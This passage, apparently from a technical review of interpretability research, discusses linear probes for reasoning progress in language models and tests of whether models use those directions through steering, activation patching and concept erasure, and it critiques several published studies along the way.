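A vector whose dot product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second recovers the first filler. Here (1, −1) works. Its dot products with the rows are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, the entries of the original filler. The vector (0, 1) recovers the second filler in the same way, giving 3 and 1. Both operations are weighted sums, so a linear probe can perform them.

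Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to real networks and derived probes from the fit instead of training them on the labels. The derived probes did about as well as ordinary ones. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-item sequences, replacing the real states with the reconstructed ones still gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time. In three large language models, the reconstruction accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance at the full stop of sentences like "the actor will see the chef".

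According to the derivation, recovery works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors need not lie in order, so a probe can find what came second even if the model has no direction running from first to last.

The sentences also can't show which roles the model uses, because the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth. Adding sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would separate grammatical role from position.

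### Making structure and position disagree

The most useful test sequences are those in which the structure of interest and the number of tokens so far give different answers. Bracket strings make this easy. Both of these have eight tokens and end with the same four:

| String | Position | Last four tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((((()() | 8 |() | 4 |
|()()() | 8 |() | 0 |

If two strings end at the same position and share their last four tokens, a probe that distinguishes them must be using other information. A test set of many such pairs would be stricter than a random sample, in which most strings can be told apart in several ways.

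The same idea could apply to progress through a written solution. A researcher could have a model write out Liang and Pan's updates, using about 5 tokens per update in some traces and 20 in others. At token 40, a terse trace would have covered about eight updates and a wordy one about two. Varying the total number of updates independently of the style would also keep style from predicting progress. The steps should not be numbered in the text, because the probe could then decode the count from those numbers.

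Even then, both the token count and the number of completed updates would only rise. A maze allows a harder test because a path that enters a dead end has to come back. If a model describes the path one move at a time, the token count keeps growing while the distance to the exit sometimes increases. If a probe trained on direct paths tracks distance to the exit, its progress estimate should fall on the way into a dead end. If it tracks token position, the estimate should rise.

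## Does the model use the direction that a probe finds?

To test whether a model uses a quantity that a probe recovers, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see how this affects the text. They can add a direction (steering), copy a state from another run (activation patching) or remove information (erasure).

### What each intervention changes

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states during generation:

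h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. If the output changes as predicted, and random directions of the same length don't have the same effect, the direction can influence the behaviour. However, a strong push can move the states to values that never occur in ordinary text, where the model may behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

Activation patching uses values that really occur. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run (the donor) into the same layer of the other, and lets the model continue. If the output changes to match the donor run, something in the copied state caused the change. A whole state holds the topic and the likely next word as well as any estimate of progress, so a stricter version copies only the reading of one probe:

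h′ = h + d(w · h_donor − w · h) / (w · d)

The vector w holds the probe's weights, and d is the direction along which the researcher changes the state. After the change, the probe's reading is the same as in the donor run. Even this method can mislead, because patching part of a state can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this problem among the illusions of causal methods.

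Erasure tests whether the model does worse without the information that the probe finds. In amnesic probing, the researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction of its weights from the hidden states, and repeats this until no new probe succeeds. The researcher then compares how much worse the model does with how much worse it does after removing the same number of random directions.

One round of removal may not be enough. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (p + n, n), where p is progress and n is something unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. The perfect probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so w = (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (p/2 + n, p/2 + n), and a new probe can still recover p with an R² of 0.2. A second round removes the rest, including n, so any harm to the model might come from losing n.

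Later linear methods, such as LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), avoid this by using two vectors. One is w. The other is c, the covariance of the state with the label, which gives the direction in which the states shift on average as the label increases. With μ as the average state, the method subtracts

c (w · (h − μ)) / (w · c)

In the example, c is (1, 0), so the subtraction leaves (n, n). Linear regression can no longer recover p, and n is intact. Nonlinear traces of p may remain. For example, if the states lie on a half circle, erasing position linearly still leaves each state's distance from the middle of the range.

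The difference between w and c also matters for steering, because the best direction for reading a quantity is not always the best one for changing it. In the example, adding w to the state raises p by 2 and lowers n by 1, while adding c changes only p. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two kinds of direction for 150 probes. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and the direction in which the states shifted as its output changed was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

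A model may still use a quantity even if erasing it does no harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks as *overdetermined*, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour, so others can compensate when one is disabled. Later layers could also recompute progress from the text. The erasure may also come at too late a layer, as with bracket depth, which was removed after attention had already found the matching bracket.

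### Speeding up the reasoning

Eisenstadt and colleagues used the weights of their progress probe as a steering vector. At every token, they added a multiple of the weights to the last layer's state, which raises the probe's reading. They expected this to make the model finish its reasoning sooner, and called the method overclocking.

They tested it on 420 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems that they had not used to train the probe, with a cap on the number of tokens. They compared it with a prompt that asked for concise reasoning. The table gives the number of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with α = 100 for the vector.

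| | MATH-500, 512 tokens | MATH-500, 1,024 | MATH-500, 2,048 | GSM8K, 256 tokens | GSM8K, 512 | GSM8K, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36 | 154 | 278 | 12 | 221 | 285 |
| Concise prompt | 53 | 211 | 316 | 16 | 224 | 285 |
| Vector | 100 | 201 | 284 | 36 | 245 | 285 |
| Vector and concise prompt | 148 | 256 | 300 | 45 | 247 | 284 |

With the tightest token caps, the vector roughly tripled the number of correct answers and did much better than the prompt. With 1,024 or 2,048 tokens on MATH-500, the prompt did better. On the smaller Llama-8B model, the prompt did better than the vector in all six settings. On MATH-500 with 512 tokens, for instance, the model got 50 correct answers with the prompt and 26 with the vector. With 2,048 tokens, it got fewer correct answers with the vector than without steering (102 against 112). Llama's scores also depend on formatting, because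 the model often failed to put its answer in the required box.

Eisenstadt and colleagues write that the extra correct answers did not come with a higher error rate, which is true on MATH-500 with a 512-token cap but not with a 2,048-token cap. At 512 tokens, 2 of the unsteered Qwen model's 38 answers were wrong, compared with 6 of the steered model's 106. At 2,048 tokens, wrong answers rose from 2 of 280 to 12 of 296. With the vector and the concise prompt together, 37 of 337 were wrong, compared with 5 of 321 for the prompt alone. The vector seems to help mainly by letting the model finish before the cap, and once there is enough room to finish, shorter reasoning starts to reduce accuracy.

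Every positive strength they tried shortened the reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama with the concise prompt went from about 500 tokens to fewer than 350. They take this as evidence that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation and doesn't just correlate with progress.

### A constant bias would do the same

That conclusion does not follow, because of where they added the vector. Only the final matrix comes after that point, and it scores each possible next token v by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a vector u_v. Adding αθ, where θ is the progress vector, changes the score to

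u_v · h + α(u_v · θ)

The added term is different for each token in the vocabulary, but it is the same at every point in every trace. (If the model rescales the state after the addition, the size of the term varies somewhat, but it still favours the same tokens.) Someone who had never trained a probe could add the same constants to the scores and get the same text.

Eisenstadt and colleagues chose this place so that the change would not alter the stored values that later tokens attend to. But this also means no attention or feed-forward block receives the altered progress reading, so the steering can affect later reasoning only through the words it causes the model to write. The experiment therefore can't show that any of those blocks use progress to determine what the model does next.

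Adding a small bias to a token's score can greatly change the length of the reasoning. If the marker that ends the reasoning has a probability of 0.1 per cent at every token, the average length is 1,000 tokens. Raising the marker's score by 1 increases the probability to about 0.27 per cent and cuts the average length to about 370. Lowering the score of "Wait" could also shorten the reasoning. If the model is equally likely to write "Wait" or stop after each solution, it rechecks its answer once on average, and lowering the score by 1 reduces that average to 0.37.

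The vector might also change how the reasoning begins. In two of the published examples, the unsteered model begins with "Okay, so", while the steered one begins with "To compute" or "To solve". Other researchers found that swapping the first token of a passage can change how much a model goes on to write.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one, and its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. When they put "To" at the end of the prompt and left out the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For a Llama model, the word was "Step" and the effect was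 weaker.

The progress vector is a different vector, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible. A researcher could easily test it by computing u_v · θ for every token to see which tokens' scores the vector raises and lowers most. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) takes a similar measurement, the cosine similarity between steering vectors and token vectors. The researcher could then change only the scores of the end marker and "Wait", by the same amounts as the vector does, and check how much of the shortening remains. Eisenstadt and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with random directions.

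### Vectors with an effect beyond single words

Sheng and colleagues steered models with the average difference between the hidden states for hard and easy problems, taken just before the reasoning begins. Subtracting this vector shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount of it raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

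The steering seems to act mostly through one token, the end-of-reasoning marker. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it changed that marker's score far more than the scores of random tokens or the end-of-text marker. Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning but did not affect the length of the final answer. A bias on the end-of-reasoning marker would have the same result, because the model has already written that marker when the final answer starts. The study doesn't show whether the model computes the change in score from an estimate of the effort needed or whether the vector simply pushes the score up or down.

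A vector for backtracking is harder to explain as a bias toward certain words. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the moments when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B abandons a line of reasoning. They averaged the model's layer-10 hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens *before* these moments and subtracted the overall average. Adding this vector during generation made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

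They also computed the vector from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that the reasoning model was made from. This version did not point noticeably towards the output vectors for "wait" or "but", yet it still made the reasoning model backtrack. Neither version made the base model backtrack, so later layers of the reasoning model must respond to the direction in a way that those of the base model do not. Vectors from later layers did point towards the backtracking words, but they steered less effectively.

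They found that random noise also made "Wait" more common, so without random controls, a general disturbance can be mistaken for a specific effect of steering. The steering direction was also a poor probe, which shows that a direction can change a behaviour without being a reliable sign of it. The steering direction was present in much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and was sometimes absent when the model did backtrack.

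### Longer and shorter answers

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with their remaining-length probe. The probe reads every layer, so they split its weights by layer and tested the parts for layers 8, 16 and 24 separately. A positive steering strength should make answers longer and a negative one shorter. The table gives the ratio of steered to unsteered length, as a geometric mean over questions.

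| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | α = +4 | α = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3.25 | 4.77 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

Steering at layer 24 changed the average answer length steadily in the expected direction, from 155 tokens to 283, compared with 227 without steering. The unsteered model assigned the steered text only somewhat lower probability than its own. At most 2.1 per cent of answers reached the cap of 1,024 tokens. The researchers did not measure whether the answers stayed correct.

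Steering worked badly at the other two layers. At layer 8, a push of α = 4, meant to lengthen answers, shortened them, and a push of −8 left only about 22 tokens of very improbable text. At layer 16, a push of 4 made 67 per cent of answers reach the cap. The researchers state that they chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to 8 after seeing these results.

Layers 8 and 16 may still have a usable length signal despite these failures. When a probe reads several layers together, the slice for one layer may only correct for noise in another. In the earlier example, suppose layer 24 contains p + n and layer 8 contains only n. The slice for layer 8 then has a weight of −1, although that layer has no information about progress, and steering with it would change only n. Probes fitted to one layer at a time would give a fairer test. The same α may also push early layers relatively harder, because residual-stream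 vectors usually get longer with depth.

Merzouk and colleagues did not steer with random directions for comparison. They point out that at layer 24 positive pushes lengthened the answers and negative ones shortened them, as a specific effect would. This is weak evidence, because small pushes along almost any direction that slightly changes the score of the end-of-text token will also lengthen answers one way and shorten them the other. With a random direction, positive pushes would be the ones that lengthen answers half the time. A better test is whether the probe's direction changes length much more than random directions that disturb the text equally.

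### The best layers for probing and steering

A probe's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to where steering will work. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options. Their probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2 per cent), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and became much less effective from layer 23.

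The best setting, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Negative steering had the opposite effect, and shifted open-ended text from strategic plans towards immediate priorities. Text quality fell when the researchers increased the steering strength further.

Their patching experiments suggest a reason for the gap. The attention block in layer 24 had a larger effect on the choice than any other attention block. Steering at layer 22 changes the input to that block, but steering at layer 26 comes too late to affect it. The state at layer 26 may be easy to read because it already contains the outcome. If so, a researcher who steers only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the information.

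Other studies also find the strongest effects well before the end of the network. The backtracking vector worked best around layer 10 of 32. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) removed vectors for several reasoning behaviours from one layer at a time in three models. Next-token predictions changed most when the vectors were removed from the middle layers.

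A quantity that is easy to read and steer may have little influence on the model's choices, even when the task requires it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option could pay out in time, but the model chose the second in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the options, even though the time horizons formed ordered clusters in its hidden states.

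### Steering a clock in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. For these models, progress means the share of tokens already filled in. The model doesn't receive this number directly, but its input shows how many masks are left.

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) looked for this quantity in two such models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. In LLaDA, small nonlinear probes recovered it from a single token's state with an R² above 0.5 at every layer. This is easier than recovering progress through an ordinary reasoning trace, because the model only has to count masks, not predict where the text will end.

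For steering, the researchers divided progress into 100 bins and averaged the states in each. They then replaced the average for the current bin with the average for a target bin:

h′ = h − μ_current + μ_target

At layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA, moving the states towards a later stage made the model's predictions more confident, and moving them towards an earlier stage made them less confident. Random vectors of the same length produced no consistent trend and changed the predictions only about half as much. Steering within two dimensions worked nearly as well as using the full vector. The part of the vector outside those two dimensions, scaled up to the same length, had incoherent effects.

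With these controls, the evidence for a specific effect is stronger than in the studies of reasoning length. But the average state at a late stage reflects everything typical of that stage, including the confidence that comes from seeing most of the answer. Adding it near the output could make the predictions more confident even if the model doesn't use a representation of its progress. Averaging only over states with equally confident predictions would help separate progress from confidence.

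Steering in early layers had about the same effect as using random vectors. When Rulli and colleagues changed the states at layer 6, the probes' readings gradually returned almost to their unsteered values by the final blocks, except for extreme targets. The researchers conclude that the model recomputes the signal in later layers. This is plausible because every attention block still has access to the masks. Erasing such a signal at one layer might therefore do no harm, even if the model relies on it later.

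### Probing for the result of a patch

Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened first and probed afterwards. In their patching experiment, they took a hidden state from the written reasoning and put it in place of the last hidden state of a direct prompt, which asked for an immediate answer. They labelled the inserted state *recovering* if the model then answered correctly, and *failed* otherwise. Across 25 tasks, an average of 17 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's states and 28 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's were recovering.

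Linear probes predicted these labels nearly as well for Qwen (an average AUROC of 0.80) as for Llama. Probes trained on one task also beat chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs for each model. The label has an advantage over a token count because it records what a state can make the model do. But the patch inserts the whole state, so the probe's direction may only correlate with whatever made the patch work.

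The researchers also built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its failed states from the average of its recovering states. They rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in that direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent, with about a tenth as many tokens as written reasoning, which reached 69 per cent.

The labels depend on the correct answer, so this may not be a shortcut to the solution. If the answer to a question is "true", the recovering states are the ones that made the model say "true", and their average may simply push it to say "true" again. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46 per cent, and so did predicting each question's direction from the prompt alone. The results show that a suitable change to one state can produce the right answer, but not that the model has a general direction for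 solving problems.

The same approach could give better labels for progress. A researcher could insert states from different points in a trace into one fixed context, let the model continue several times from each, and use the average length of the continuations as the label. Comparing a probe trained on this label with an ordinary remaining-length probe would show whether states that predict a long remainder also cause one.

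### Does the unaltered model consult the direction?

Merzouk and colleagues sum up the limit of their steering results as "Usability is not use". Steering can show that the model is able to use a direction, but they say that patching or removing natural activity would be needed to show that it does. This matters because the model normally works with small differences between its own states, not with an added vector. The line-break study came closer to such a test by swapping the average states that correspond to different character counts.

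For a reasoning model, the experiment could work as follows:

1. **Choose the direction in advance.** Fit probes for remaining length at several middle layers, with token position controlled for. Choose the layer and direction on one set of problems and run the test on another.
2. **Find natural pairs.** Sample many traces for each problem. Look for two that have reached the same token number and the same kind of point, such as the end of a paragraph, but have different probe readings. Let the model continue many times from each to measure the true average remaining lengths.
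3. **Swap the readings.** Over the last 50 tokens or so before that point, give each trace the other's readings with the patching formula, and leave the rest of the states alone. Then sample new continuations.
4. **Remove the variation.** In ordinary generation, hold the reading at its average for each token number, so that it no longer differs between traces. Check whether the model still stops at sensible times.

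Suppose the two traces have 200 and 600 tokens left on average. If swapping their readings along the probe's direction raises the first trace's average to 300, the direction accounts for a quarter of the 400-token difference in that trace. Swaps along random directions with the same variance across natural states should have much less effect.

To rule out a constant bias on particular words, the researcher could subtract the added difference again just before the final matrix. Any remaining effect must have passed through the later layers. This control would have been impossible for the progress vector of Eisenstadt and colleagues, because there were no later layers to process it.

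If swapping the readings changes the remaining length and removing their variation makes the model stop at worse times, the unaltered model very probably uses the direction. If swapping changes the length but removal doesn't worsen the stopping times, the model may have another copy of the estimate, or the swap may have activated a pathway that is normally inactive. Probing later layers after the removal would show whether they recover the estimate. If neither intervention has an effect, the direction at that layer is probably a by-product.

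A positive result would not show what the direction represents. A model might stop because it is confident in its answer, and confidence usually rises as the remaining length falls. Pairs in which the model is equally confident but has different amounts left to write would help distinguish confidence from progress. If the swap no longer changed the length in those pairs, the model would be using confidence, and the probe would have found a direction for confidence rather than progress.
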